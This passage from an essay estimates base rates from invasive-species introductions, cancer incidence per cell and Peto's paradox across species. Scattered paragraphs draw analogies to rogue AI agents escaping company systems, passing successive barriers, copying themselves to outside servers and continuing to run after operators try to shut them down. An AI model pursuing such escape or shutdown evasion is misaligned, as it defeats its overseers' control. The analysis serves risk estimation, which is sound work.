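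Most of the rise in survival came between 10 and 100 founders. Populations near the bottom of that range usually failed and those near the top usually survived, so raising a release from 100 to 1,000 adds little. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise governments to cut the number of arrivals to single figures or zero. Single figures still leave some risk, because in a few experiments populations with fewer than ten founders had a better than 80% chance of survival. These experiments set a low bar for success, since a population only had to last for a set period longer than one generation.

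The number of founders had a weaker effect for plants than for animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. The effect was also weaker in studies that accounted for other factors, such as how many young a species produces, so part of the raw link between founder numbers and success probably comes from factors that are correlated with founder numbers.

### The dispute over bird introductions

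Birds have some of the best historical records. In the nineteenth century, settlers in New Zealand formed acclimatisation societies to bring in species they knew from home, and kept notes on what they released. The species that established there were the ones people had released in larger numbers and more often. Moulton and colleagues (2014) objected that people may have gone on releasing a bird because the first releases had worked, in which case success caused the large numbers.

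Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, extended the argument to a worldwide set of 832 introductions. They objected that the records give only a total for each species and place, often without saying when the releases happened. One entry lists 4,114,235 common pheasants, far more than are needed to start a population, and hunters often had birds added to existing populations. The data also list the whole United States as one location, although a species can succeed in one part of the country and fail in another.

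In their own tests, they found no reliable effect of the number of birds released. Among 227 introductions of 2 to 10 birds, success did not rise with the number released. The overall success rate was 28%, not significantly lower than the 34% for introductions of 11 to 100. They also sorted all 832 introductions into 38 size classes and again found no significant trend. An analysis of the individual introductions showed a significant positive effect, but they rejected it because it combined so many different species, places and periods.

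*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020), a reply in the same journal, *PeerJ*, reports serious mistakes in the original paper. It found that the 38 classes held from 4 to 227 introductions each, and that the original paper had miscalculated the uncertainty in each class's success rate. For the smallest groups of birds, the 28% success rate should have had a margin from 23% to 34%, but the published graph showed one from below zero to almost 100%. With the uncertainty calculated correctly, the same 38 classes show a clear rise in success as the number of birds released increases.

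The rise is visible without any statistical model. The following totals combine the counts that Moulton and Cropper published for their 38 classes.

| Birds introduced | Introductions | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

The drop in the last row is probably due to game birds such as pheasants and quail. People tend to introduce them in very large numbers, but these birds do worse than others when the same number is released. When the reanalysis controlled for the kind of bird and the location, the effect of the number released became stronger.

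The effect of founder numbers was still much weaker in the bird records than in the experiments. Releasing ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4 in the simple analysis and by about 2.6 after allowing for species and location, whereas a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds by 11 in the pooled experiments. One reason is that many of the introductions involved hundreds or thousands of birds, a range in which extra founders add little. Another is that settlers released birds in many unsuitable places, whereas an experimenter can supply healthy plants and keep them watered. In the fuller analysis, the number of birds explained about 12% of the variation in success, and number, species and location together explained 48%.

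The smallest releases remain puzzling. Of 67 introductions of just two birds, 27% succeeded. If each bird had the same independent chance of founding a population, introductions of ten birds should succeed about 79% of the time, but only 4 of 17 did. The reanalysis dismisses the comparison because the range from 2 to 10 is narrow, but the simple model predicts a large difference even within that range. Some pairs may have succeeded because they were released in very good locations. Unrecorded failures probably also make the success rate for two birds look higher than it was.

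The worry about cause and effect is weaker than it first appears. An earlier study by Blackburn and colleagues (2013), which the reanalysis cites, found that early success did not consistently lead people to release more birds, and that the number released still predicted success when people released all the birds at once. The experiments are better evidence, because early success could not affect how many insects a researcher put at a site. So more founders do raise a population's chance of establishing itself. But Moulton and Cropper are right that the species and the place matter a great deal, and historical totals are a poor guide to how many founders a population needs.

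### Establishing and doing harm

All of this evidence concerns whether a population establishes. Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024), in *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands*, also studied invasive species, meaning those that spread and do harm. They used data on 4,308 non-native plant species across 46 islands and archipelagos to examine which features of an island were associated with more established species and which with more invasive ones.

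Islands where people had changed more of the land had more established species, but land use was not strongly linked to invasion. Hotter islands had more invasive species but not more established ones. Larger and more mountainous islands, which have a wider range of habitats, had more of both.

Nobody knows how many times people brought each plant to each island, so Pfadenhauer and colleagues treat land use as a rough stand-in for the number of introductions. Farms and towns also clear the ground, which may help new plants to establish even if people bring in no more of them. The study compares islands as they are, so it can't prove what caused the differences. But its result makes sense, because bringing in more seeds helps a plant through the early period when bad luck can easily kill it. Once thousands of plants are growing on the island, a few more seeds make little difference, and the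 climate may determine whether the plant takes over.

More attempts can therefore raise the odds at one stage and do nothing at the next. If 100 attempts each have an independent 5% chance of establishing a population, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If every established population then has its own 10% chance of doing harm, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the 100 attempts ends in harm. But harm may depend on something they all share, such as whether the island is warm enough. If there is a 10% chance that the island is warm enough, and every established population does harm when it is, the overall chance of harm is just under 10%, and a thousand more attempts would hardly change it.

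The number of AI agents may likewise matter more for whether any escape than for what happens afterward. Running more agents gives more chances for one to get out of a company's systems, unless those systems stop every agent. What an escaped agent can do next may depend mostly on how well other people have protected their computers, which could be the same for every agent that gets out. The number of escaped agents would still matter if they could help each other.

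## Cancer registries and tissue studies: the odds for one cell

Biologists can estimate how many cells a body contains, and cancer registries record nearly every diagnosis in the regions they cover. Together, these numbers give a rough value of p for a single cell. By contrast, nobody knows how many seeds people have carried to an island.

### The estimate

Lifetime incidence is the share of people who are diagnosed with a disease during their lives. The American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) puts it at 39.2% for American men and 38.7% for American women. These figures leave out the two most common skin cancers and most tumours that have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Statistics* gives 38.9% for both sexes together. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026),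 from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), puts the worldwide figure at about 1 in 5. Cancer rates are generally highest in countries where people live longest, so the higher American figure doesn't mean that each cell is twice as likely to become cancerous.

*The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) combines published measurements of some 400 cell types in 60 tissues to estimate that a 70 kg man has about 36 trillion cells and a 60 kg woman about 28 trillion. Earlier surveys estimated 30 to 37 trillion. All of these totals are rough, because counts of a single cell type often differ between studies by a factor of two to four.

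If each of n cells independently has a chance p of founding a cancer that doctors diagnose, then

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.389

Because p is tiny, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), so np = −ln(0.611) = 0.49. On average, about one cell starts a cancer for every two people. With 36 trillion cells per person, p is about 1 in 73 trillion. Using the worldwide incidence of 1 in 5 instead, p is about 1 in 160 trillion.

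Most of those cells could never start a cancer. About 29 trillion are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and cannot divide. If we leave them out, 7 trillion cells remain and p rises to 1 in 14 trillion.

Counting cell divisions instead of cells lowers the odds. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021) reports Ron Sender and Ron Milo's estimate that the body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, nine-tenths of them blood cells. Over 80 years that makes about ten quadrillion new cells. BioNumbers' *Number of cell divisions in an average human lifespan* gives a textbook figure of the same size. The chance per division is then about 1 in 20 quadrillion. The body replaces most of its cells many times, so the 1 in 73 trillion figure is the chance for a place in the body that a long series of cells occupies in turn.

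Most new cells soon die. Stem cells, the long-lived cells that renew a tissue, probably matter most for cancer because a mutation (a lasting change in a cell's DNA) can survive in them for decades. The lining of the colon, for example, has about 15 million tiny pits called crypts, each with about 2,000 cells. Calabrese and Shibata (2010), in *A simple algebraic cancer equation*, found that either 8 or 40 stem cells per crypt could fit the American data on colorectal cancer, depending on their other assumptions. About 4% of Americans get that cancer. That risk works out to about 1 in 740 billion per cell in the lining, or between 1 in 3 billion and 1 in 15 billion per stem cell if it is divided among the stem cells alone.

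| What we count | Number | Chance that one founds a diagnosed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cell divisions in a lifetime | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 20 quadrillion |
| All cells in a man's body | 36 trillion | 1 in 73 trillion |
| Cells with a nucleus | 7 trillion | 1 in 14 trillion |
| Cells in the colon lining (colorectal cancer only) | 30 billion | 1 in 740 billion |
| Stem cells in the colon lining (colorectal cancer only) | 120 to 600 million | 1 in 3 billion to 1 in 15 billion |

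An estimate for AI agents would shift in the same way. Suppose most agents run for a few minutes without internet access, while a few run for weeks with passwords and memory. A success rate averaged over all of them would make the long-running agents look much safer than they are.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same p and that every cell is independent. But cells can share causes of cancer. Smoking raises the odds for all the cells in a lung, and a person can inherit a mutation that every cell carries. If only half of all people were at any risk, for example, the same 38.9% would imply an average p about one and a half times as high.

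### Why one mutation is not enough

BioNumbers' *Number of epithelial cell divisions in small intestine during lifetime* quotes a puzzle that the biologist John Cairns pointed out in 1975. A human body goes through some 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and any given gene mutates about once in a million divisions, so every gene mutates about ten billion times. If a single mutation in the right gene could make a cell cancerous, nobody would survive childhood.

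The usual answer is that one line of cells has to collect several changes. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, worked out what this implies for cancer at different ages. Suppose a cell needs k changes in a fixed order, and that each happens with a small, constant probability per year: u₁ for the first, u₂ for the next, and so on. By age t, the chance that a cell has had a particular change is about its yearly probability times t. The chance that it has had the first k − 1 changes in the right order is about

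u₁u₂…uₖ₋₁ t^(k−1) / (k − 1)!

The factorial is there because k − 1 changes can happen in (k − 1)! different orders, and only one is right. A tumour starts when a cell that has all of these gets the last change, at rate uₖ. With N cells, the number of new cancers per person per year at age t is therefore about

N u₁u₂…uₖ t^(k−1) / (k − 1)!

Only t changes as a person ages, so incidence should rise with the (k − 1)th power of age. If a cell needs seven changes, doubling a person's age multiplies the yearly risk by 2^6, or 64.

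Armitage and Doll compared this with cancer deaths in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951. Between the ages of 25 and 74, deaths from cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas rose roughly as age to the power of 5 to 6.5, which fits six or seven changes. Cancers of the lung, breast and prostate did not fit this pattern. They attributed this to smoking habits and hormones, which change over time and so violate the assumption that the yearly probabilities are constant.

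An earlier explanation of the same pattern held that six or seven cancer cells had to come together before they could grow, a requirement similar to the Allee threshold in invading species. Armitage and Doll rejected it because it implied that doubling the dose of a cancer-causing chemical would multiply the number of tumours by 32 or 64, whereas in experiments the number roughly doubled.

The steep rise with age is good evidence that cancer needs more than one step, but poor evidence for any exact number. Armitage and Doll warned that fewer steps could explain the rise if one of them became more likely with age, and that deaths from coronary thrombosis rise in a similar way. *What can we learn from the population incidence of cancer?*, a later retrospective on their work, finds that researchers have never agreed on the number or nature of the steps. In *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*,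 Yasui and Liu (2025) fitted a version of the model to modern American data on nine kinds of cancer and found that 10 or 13 steps often fit about as well as seven. *A mechanistic interpretation of mutation risk across biological scales* (2026) notes that the rise also levels off at very old ages.

Calabrese and Shibata's colon model shows how the steps combine to give a tiny p. They assume that a stem cell divides every four days and needs mutations in six groups of genes to become cancerous, each with a 3 in a million chance of mutating at a division. By age 80, after about 7,300 divisions, a given stem cell has about a 2% chance of having each mutation and about a 1 in 10 billion chance of having all six. With 120 million stem cells, a person has about a 1.2% chance of colorectal cancer.

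That is less than a third of the 4% in the American Cancer Society's table, but a mutation rate only about 22% higher would close the gap, because the calculation multiplies by the rate six times. Similarly, if an AI agent's chance of passing each of six independent barriers rose by about a fifth, its chance of passing all six would roughly triple.

The model also implies that cells with only some of the changes should be very common. *On evolutionary origin of cancer* makes a similar calculation for the whole body, assuming that a cell needs four mutations to found a tumour and that no cells die during growth. When the first cell with four mutations appears, about 31 billion cells have one, 14 million have two and 3,900 have three, so nearly every cell that gets a first mutation gets no further.

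The body makes the later steps harder. Cells repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged cells often self-destruct. Immune cells destroy others. Tissue structure also helps. *The nature of cancer research* (2015) explains that most divisions take place in short-lived lines of cells, which die out before they can collect enough changes to become cancerous. The stem cells that produce these lines divide less often. A body can make many cells without any one line dividing often, since a single cell can in principle produce 36 trillion descendants in about 45 rounds of doubling. *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism* (2017) examines mathematically how such layers of cells limit mutations.

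### Whether more divisions mean more cancer

If every stem-cell division carried the same small risk, tissues with more divisions would get more cancer. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein tested this by plotting the lifetime risk of 31 cancers in the United States against the estimated number of stem-cell divisions in the tissue where each cancer starts. The two were closely related. In a reply to critics, *Musings on the theory that variation in cancer risk among tissues* (2015), they merged overlapping groups to leave 25 cancers and still found a correlation of 0.80 on logarithmic scales.

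The square of 0.80 is 0.64, so the number of divisions statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in risk between tissues, with a plausible range from 35% to 83%. Tomasetti and Vogelstein attributed this to "bad luck", meaning the roughly three copying errors that occur each time a cell divides, even in someone who avoids every known cause of cancer. In 2017, with Lu Li, they repeated the comparison for 17 cancers in 69 countries and again found a typical correlation of 0.80. They also estimated from DNA sequences and health records that copying errors cause two-thirds of the mutations in human cancers.

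The number of cells can make a large difference to cancer risk. The supplementary table of the 2015 paper gives a lifetime risk of 30% for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and 0.41% for one kind of acute leukaemia, about a seventyfold difference. But the skin has about 5.8 billion of the relevant stem cells, and the bone marrow only 135 million. The chance per stem cell is therefore about 1 in 16 billion in the skin and 1 in 33 billion in the marrow, only a twofold difference.

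Other tissues fit less well. Stem cells in the small intestine divide far more often than those that give rise to glioblastoma, a brain cancer, yet glioblastoma is more common than cancer of the small intestine. Tomasetti and Vogelstein concede that their cell counts could be wrong, something else could protect the intestine, or their theory could be flawed. They also left out breast and prostate cancer, two of the most common cancers, because too little was known about the stem cells involved. *Quantifying substantial carcinogenesis of genetic and environmental factors from measurement error* addresses errors in the division counts, which affect any attempt to separate luck from other causes.

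The correlation can't show that two-thirds of cancers are unavoidable, although many news reports interpreted it that way. If pollution multiplied the risk of every cancer by ten, every point on a logarithmic graph would move up by the same distance and the correlation would still be 0.80, but pollution would account for nine in ten cancers. Tomasetti and Vogelstein agree that their original result concerns differences in risk between tissues. Their separate estimate that about two-thirds of the risk itself comes from stem-cell divisions assumes that environmental and inherited causes are evenly spread through the population.

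Both sides have drawn on data from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared nine cancers and found that radiation did not cause a larger increase in cancer in tissues with more stem-cell divisions. They argue that environmental causes therefore can't explain their correlation. But the result also means that the same dose of radiation harms some tissues much more than others, for reasons that have little to do with how much their stem cells divide. *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* extends this objection to smoking.

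Age is a more basic obstacle to estimating a single risk per division. *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism* points out that, across tissues, a hundred times as many divisions goes with only about ten times as much cancer, so the risk per division is about ten times lower in the busier tissue. Within a tissue, divisions add up steadily with age, but *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Cancer Incidences* found that for most cancers the risk rises much more steeply than the trend across tissues would predict. The multistage model explains this steep rise, because a late division can supply the last of several changes while an early one supplies only the first. Tissues that have always divided a lot may have evolved better protection, which would help explain their lower risk per division.

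So the number of attempts matters, but p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, varies with the place and with how far earlier attempts have got. Body size also has an uneven effect, since taller people get somewhat more cancer than shorter people, but larger species do not get proportionately more than smaller ones.

### Mutant cells in healthy tissue

Registries record only the cells that succeed. To find the failures, researchers have to look for abnormal cells in people who don't have cancer.

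*High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015) sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 small samples of healthy eyelid skin from four people. Between 18% and 32% of the cells carried a kind of mutation that drives cancer, and each square centimetre held about 140 such mutations. The four-mutation model above predicts that only about 1 cell in 1,000 carries any cancer-linked mutation, but it leaves out decades of sunlight and the way a mutant cell's descendants can crowd out their neighbours.

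Mutations in cancer genes are also common in tissue that gets no sunlight. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) examined the lining of the oesophagus in nine donors aged 20 to 75. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12% to 80% of the cells had mutations in the cancer gene NOTCH1, and 2% to 37% had mutations in TP53, a gene that normally helps to stop damaged cells from dividing. Yet only 0.7% of American men and 0.2% of American women ever get oesophageal cancer.

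NOTCH1 mutations are several times more common in the healthy oesophagus than in oesophageal cancers. This suggests that they help a cell spread through normal tissue without bringing it much closer to cancer, and they may even hold cancer back. Counting every cell with a "cancer-linked" mutation therefore overstates how many are on the way to becoming tumours. An AI developer who counts every broken rule as a step towards a takeover could make the same mistake.

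An experiment in mice supports the idea that some mutant cells are protective. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, gave mice a cancer-causing chemical and followed the microscopic tumours that formed in the oesophagus, most of which soon disappeared. Groups of mutant cells in the surrounding tissue had pushed them out. The tumour cells were not dying in unusual numbers or dividing more slowly, and there was no sign of an immune attack. More tumours disappeared when the team added highly competitive mutant cells, and fewer did when they used a drug to reduce the competition.

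These tumours were only days or weeks old, so the result is weak evidence about cancers that have had time to grow. Still, it shows that an abnormal cell can fail without any defence recognising it, because other cells compete with it for space. Rogue AI agents might likewise have to compete for computing power with other agents, including some that are also breaking rules.

### Growths that stop

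Some abnormal cells form a visible growth and go no further. A common mole usually starts from a single pigment cell with a mutation that drives growth. The cell's descendants multiply for a while and then largely stop. *The transformation rate of moles (melanocytic nevi) into cutaneous melanoma* (Tsao, Bevona and colleagues, 2003) estimated how often a mole becomes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by comparing the number of melanomas that grow from moles with the number of moles in the population. Before age 40, the chance is at most about 1 in 200,000 per mole per year. For a mole present at age 20, the chance by age 80 is about 1 in 3,000 in men and about 1 in 11,000 in women. A 20-year-old man with 30 moles would therefore have about a 1% chance that one of them becomes a melanoma by age 80.

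The pancreas has growths comparable to moles, but people can't see them. Yasui and Liu describe a recent study that used machine learning to reconstruct pancreatic tissue in three dimensions and found an average of 13 precancerous growths per cubic centimetre, which implies hundreds in an adult pancreas. About 1.6% of Americans get pancreatic cancer. If a typical adult has 300 of these growths, only about 1 in 19,000 becomes a diagnosed cancer.

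Even a growth that a pathologist would call cancer may never cause trouble. Bell, Del Mar and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence of incidental prostate cancer*, pooled autopsies of men who had never been diagnosed with prostate cancer. About 5% of those under 30 had it, as did 59% of those over 79. Among American men, 12.9% are diagnosed with prostate cancer during their lives and 2.2% die of it. In Finland, Harach, Franssila and Wasenius (1985) finely sliced the thyroid gland in 101 autopsies and found small cancers in 36. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 Americans die of thyroid cancer.

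Lifetime incidence therefore depends partly on how hard doctors look. The National Cancer Institute warns that a new screening test can raise the number of recorded cases by finding cancers that would never have caused a problem. About 17% of Americans die of cancer. If we count only those deaths, p falls from 1 in 73 trillion to about 1 in 190 trillion. If we could count every small tumour that an autopsy would find, p would be higher than either figure. The number of recorded AI incidents will likewise depend on how closely companies monitor their agents.

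### Cells that leave a tumour

Most cancer deaths happen after cells from the first tumour have settled elsewhere in the body and formed new tumours, called metastases. Researchers can directly count the cells that fail to do this. In *Multistep nature of metastatic inefficiency*, Luzzi, MacDonald and colleagues (1998) injected mouse melanoma cells into a vein that leads to the liver and tracked what became of them.

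| Stage | Share that passed it | Share of injected cells still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Survived and moved from the blood into the liver by day 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Formed a cluster of 4 to 16 cells by day 3 | 1 in 40 | 2% |
| Grew into a visible tumour by day 13 | 1 in 100 | 0.02% |

Almost all the losses came after the cells had entered the new organ, when they failed to start growing or to keep growing. Most of the small clusters disappeared.

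Only 1 injected cell in 5,000 produced a tumour, but a million such cells would produce about 200. In one respect, the experiment probably overstates how often ordinary cancer cells succeed, because these cells came from a laboratory line and, being injected, did not have to break out of a tumour. It also lasted only 13 days, and on the last day 36% of the injected cells were still in the liver as single cells, most of them neither dividing nor dying.

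Those cells make the failure rate hard to state because they had not founded a tumour but had not died either, and a dormant cell can sometimes start to grow again years later. An AI agent lying idle on a stranger's server should likewise count as neither a success nor a failure until someone deletes it.

### How hard the last step is

Yasui and Liu argue that a single event near the end of the process is much harder than the rest. Part of their evidence comes from 140,566 Americans with a first kidney cancer, of whom 2,316 developed a separate cancer in the other kidney at least a year later. The yearly risk of this second cancer stayed nearly constant for decades, whatever the patients' age at the first diagnosis. If the cells in the other kidney still needed several changes, the risk should have climbed steeply as the patients aged. Studies of breast cancer had already found the same pattern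 of nearly constant risk in the other breast, and in the twins and other relatives of women with the disease.

In the multistage formula, a constant risk means k = 1, so the cells need only one more change. Yasui and Liu suggest that mutant cells compete until a few large families fill the tissue, after which the number of nearly cancerous cells stops growing. Something like this happens in blood, where one study they cite found that the number of contributing stem cells drops from between 20,000 and 200,000 to fewer than 20 by age 75. In their account, the risk for the whole population keeps rising with age because people reach their plateau at different ages, and most never reach it.

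That would make the average p misleading. In one of the best fits for pancreatic cancer in women, only about 10% of the population ever reaches the high plateau, nearly all of them after age 45. The rest have a much lower risk. A person's habits and inherited genes would then be a shared cause for all the cells in an organ.

The theory is still a hypothesis. It doesn't fit testicular cancer or Hodgkin lymphoma, whose incidence peaks in early adulthood, and nobody knows what the last event is. Yasui and Liu doubt that it is an ordinary mutation, because when a smoker quits, the risk of lung cancer stops rising but doesn't fall. If further mutations were needed, quitting should lower the risk by making them less frequent. A fixed pool of nearly cancerous cells, each needing one last event unrelated to smoke, would fit better.

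If they are right, many cells can be one barrier away from becoming cancers even when few succeed. Anything that weakened that barrier would quickly raise the number of cancers, without any new mutant cells. Similarly, if thousands of AI agents failed at the same last obstacle, that record would be less reassuring than if they failed at many different points, even with the same number of successes.

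### Which step counts as defection

The odds for one cell range from about 1 in 4 to 1 in 73 trillion, depending on how far the cell has to get. Only the final outcome is rare. Around a quarter of cells in sun-exposed skin have a mutation that can drive cancer. Moles and small growths in the pancreas are common in people who will never have cancer of the skin or pancreas, and more than half of very old men have an undetected prostate cancer.

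A cell with one NOTCH1 mutation has arguably not defected, since it still does its job in the lining of the oesophagus. A mole cell multiplied when it should not have, then stopped. Defection is just as hard to define for AI agents, which might use a password without permission, copy themselves to an outside server, or keep running there after their operators try to shut them down. The 1 in 4 figure corresponds to the first of these events and the 1 in 73 trillion figure to the last. The cancer figure works as a base rate for rogue AI only if whoever quotes it says which event they mean and uses a matching count of units.

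## Comparisons across species: whether more cells mean more cancer

The estimate of 1 in 73 trillion is for human cells. Mice get cancer about as often as people do, though they have about a thousandth as many cells. If a mouse cell were as unlikely as a human cell to start a cancer, a mouse would have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting cancer, so each mouse cell must be far more likely to start one. Therefore p differs between species, and comparing many species can show how it changes with the number of cells.

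### The prediction

If every cell in every animal carried the same risk, and 1% of a small species got cancer, animals with 100,000 times as many cells would develop about 1,000 cancers each.

Larger animals also tend to live longer, which should add to the problem. Nunney (2020), in *Resolving Peto’s paradox*, writes the multistage model as

lifetime risk ≈ C(ukt)^M

where C is the number of cells that could start a cancer, u is the chance of a given mutation at each division, k is the number of divisions a year, t is the lifespan and M is the number of mutations needed. As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of cells doubles it. Doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 2^M, or 16 if a cancer needs four mutations. Nunney took three kinds of cancer, set the lifetime risk of each at 1% in a mouse, and scaled the animal up to human size and lifespan. The risk of each cancer rose to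 100%.

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in 1977 that this does not happen. *The real war on cancer* (Nunney 2012) quotes his observation that a man has 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least 30 times as long, yet their chances of cancer are not vastly different. Peto found it implausible that human stem cells could be "1 billion or 1 trillion times" more resistant to cancer than those of mice. Those figures are roughly 1,000 × 30^4 and 1,000 × 30^6, the ratios the formula gives for cancers needing four and six mutations. Biologists now call the puzzle Peto's paradox.

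### What zoo records show

Zoos are the best source of cancer rates for many species, because vets there routinely examine the animals that die. Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used records of 110,148 adult mammals of 191 species from a database shared by more than 1,200 zoos. There were post-mortem records for 11,840 of the animals. The researchers counted a cancer only if the pathologist thought it had contributed to the death.

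Heavier species did not die of cancer more often. In the fitted model, the share of deaths due to cancer fell from 3.8% for a 1 kg species to 2.9% for one weighing about a tonne, and that drop could be due to chance. Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation between species. Species with twice the life expectancy had about 25% more cancer. This increase could also be due to chance, and it is far below the sixteenfold rise the formula predicts for four mutations.

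Cancer death rates did differ a great deal between species for other reasons. Vets recorded no cancer deaths in 47 species, but 57% of the kowaris (small Australian marsupials) they examined had died of cancer. Mammals that eat other mammals had the highest rates, perhaps because raw meat can carry viruses that cause cancer. Hoofed animals had the lowest, and none of 196 blackbuck antelopes had died of cancer.

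Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, added birds, reptiles and amphibians. They collected 16,049 post-mortem records from 99 institutions, covering 292 species with at least 20 animals each. Unlike Vincze's team, they also counted tumours that had not contributed to the animal's death, and they separated cancers from benign growths.

When one species was ten times as heavy as another, the share of its animals with any kind of tumour was on average 2.1 percentage points higher. For cancer alone, the difference was 0.65 points, which could be chance. In the final version of the study, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the link between mass and cancer appeared only after the team adjusted for the length of gestation. Species with long pregnancies tend to be large but get less cancer, which can hide an effect of size.

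Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger conclusion in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, but they used the same collection of records, so their result is not independent evidence. They had body sizes for 263 species: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians. Earlier studies had mostly compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species. Lynch explains that these percentages cluster near zero, which violates the assumptions of the usual statistical method. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers, allowing for the number of post-mortems. They left out 11 species with extreme results, but including them gave a similar answer.

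Larger species had more cancer, both among birds and mammals and among reptiles and amphibians. For birds and mammals, 1% more body mass went with about 0.13% more cancer, with a plausible range of 0.03% to 0.22%. Over a 100,000-fold difference in mass, that compounds to about 4.3 times as much cancer, with a range of 1.4 to 13 times. For reptiles and amphibians, 1% more body length went with about 0.40% more cancer. If mass rises with the cube of length, this is also about 0.13% more cancer for each 1% more mass.

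### Why a small rise does not end the paradox

Butler and colleagues concluded that Peto's paradox is false. Within three months, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed*. They argue that Butler's team misread the paradox, which Peto never defined as a complete lack of association between size and cancer. Peto predicted that risk should scale with the number of cells, and the puzzle is that the actual risk falls far short of this.

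Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, using Butler's own results. As body mass increases about 3,000-fold, the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7%. If every cell carried the same risk, the share would rise to nearly 100%.

The critics are right about this. If an animal has 100,000 times as many cells and 4.3 times as much cancer, each of its cells is about 23,000 times less likely to start a cancer. Even at the top of Butler's plausible range, the figure is about 8,000. Lynch suggests that both sides can be right, because a strict version of the paradox, in which size makes no difference, would be false, while a looser version, in which large animals get less cancer than their size predicts, would still hold.

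Butler and colleagues also found no clear effect of lifespan on cancer, so that half of the paradox remains. For birds and mammals, even the top of the plausible range they estimated implies only about 26% more cancer when lifespan doubles.

People who track AI incidents could misread a rising total in the same way. If ten times as many agents cause twice as many incidents, there is more harm overall, but each agent is a fifth as likely to cause an incident.

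### How far to trust the records

Half the species in the 292-species study had 35 post-mortems or fewer. If 3% of a species' animals have cancer, 35 post-mortems have about a 34% chance of finding no cancer. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025), Dujon, Biro and colleagues examined how much such small samples matter. They reanalysed the published data, then repeatedly shuffled the numbers of post-mortems among the species while keeping each species' cancer rate the same.

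In Compton's data, larger mammal species had significantly more cancer in 42 of 50 shuffles, but larger bird species did in only 8 of 50. In Vincze's data, larger mammals died of cancer slightly less often. That result was significant in 45 of 50 shuffles with one measure of cancer deaths and in 30 of 50 with another.

So larger mammals may get more tumours but die of them less. Dujon and colleagues suggest that a tumour may have to grow bigger to kill a large animal, or that zoos may take better care of their large animals. They consider the paradox unresolved, partly because nobody has good estimates of how much cancer each species should have.

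Zoo animals also eat, exercise and breed differently from wild ones, and post-mortems can miss leukaemia and small tumours. Compton's team found that most animals with tumours had died before reaching their species' average lifespan, which is evidence against the idea that zoo animals get more cancer simply because they live longer than they would in the wild.

These problems make it hard to tell whether cancer rises slightly with size, stays flat or falls slightly, but they can't explain why the enormous predicted rise is missing. Vets would have to be overlooking cancer in nearly every elephant and rhinoceros they examine to hide a rise that large.

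### Taller people and larger dogs

Within a species, individuals with more cells seem to get more cancer. In *Size matters*, Nunney (2018) calculated how much more cancer tall people should get if only the number of cells mattered. Cell number rises roughly with the square of height, so a woman who is 167 cm tall should have about 13% more cells, and 13% more risk, than one who is 157 cm. For men, an extra 10 cm should add about 11%. Large studies that allowed for age, smoking and body mass index found increases of 12% for women and 9% for men.

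| Comparison | Difference in cells (mass, for the animals) | Difference in cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women 10 cm apart in height | 13% more | 12% more |
| Men 10 cm apart in height | 11% more | 9% more |
| Birds and mammals (Butler and colleagues) | 100,000 times as many | 4.3 times as much |
| Mammals (Vincze and colleagues) | 1,000 times as many | About a quarter less, possibly by chance |

Height might instead be a sign of something else that causes cancer. Good nutrition in childhood might separately increase both height and later cancer risk, or growth hormones might increase both. Most versions of this explanation don't predict a specific number, whereas the prediction from cell number came within two percentage points of the observed figure for both sexes. That is good evidence for cell number, though it doesn't rule out the alternatives. Melanoma risk rises with height much faster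 than cell number predicts, so something else must contribute, perhaps faster cell division in taller people. Cell number also explains only about a third of the gap between men and women in cancers outside the reproductive organs.

The link with height also appears in much larger samples. *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer*, a study of 22.8 million Korean adults, found that the tallest fifth had a 28% higher risk of cancer than the shortest fifth, after allowing for age, sex, smoking, drinking, exercise, diabetes and body mass index.

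Dogs vary much more in size than people do, with some breeds weighing over 25 times as much as others. Larger breeds get more cancer. According to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, cancer is the only cause of death studied so far that becomes more common as breed weight increases.

### How the risk per cell fell

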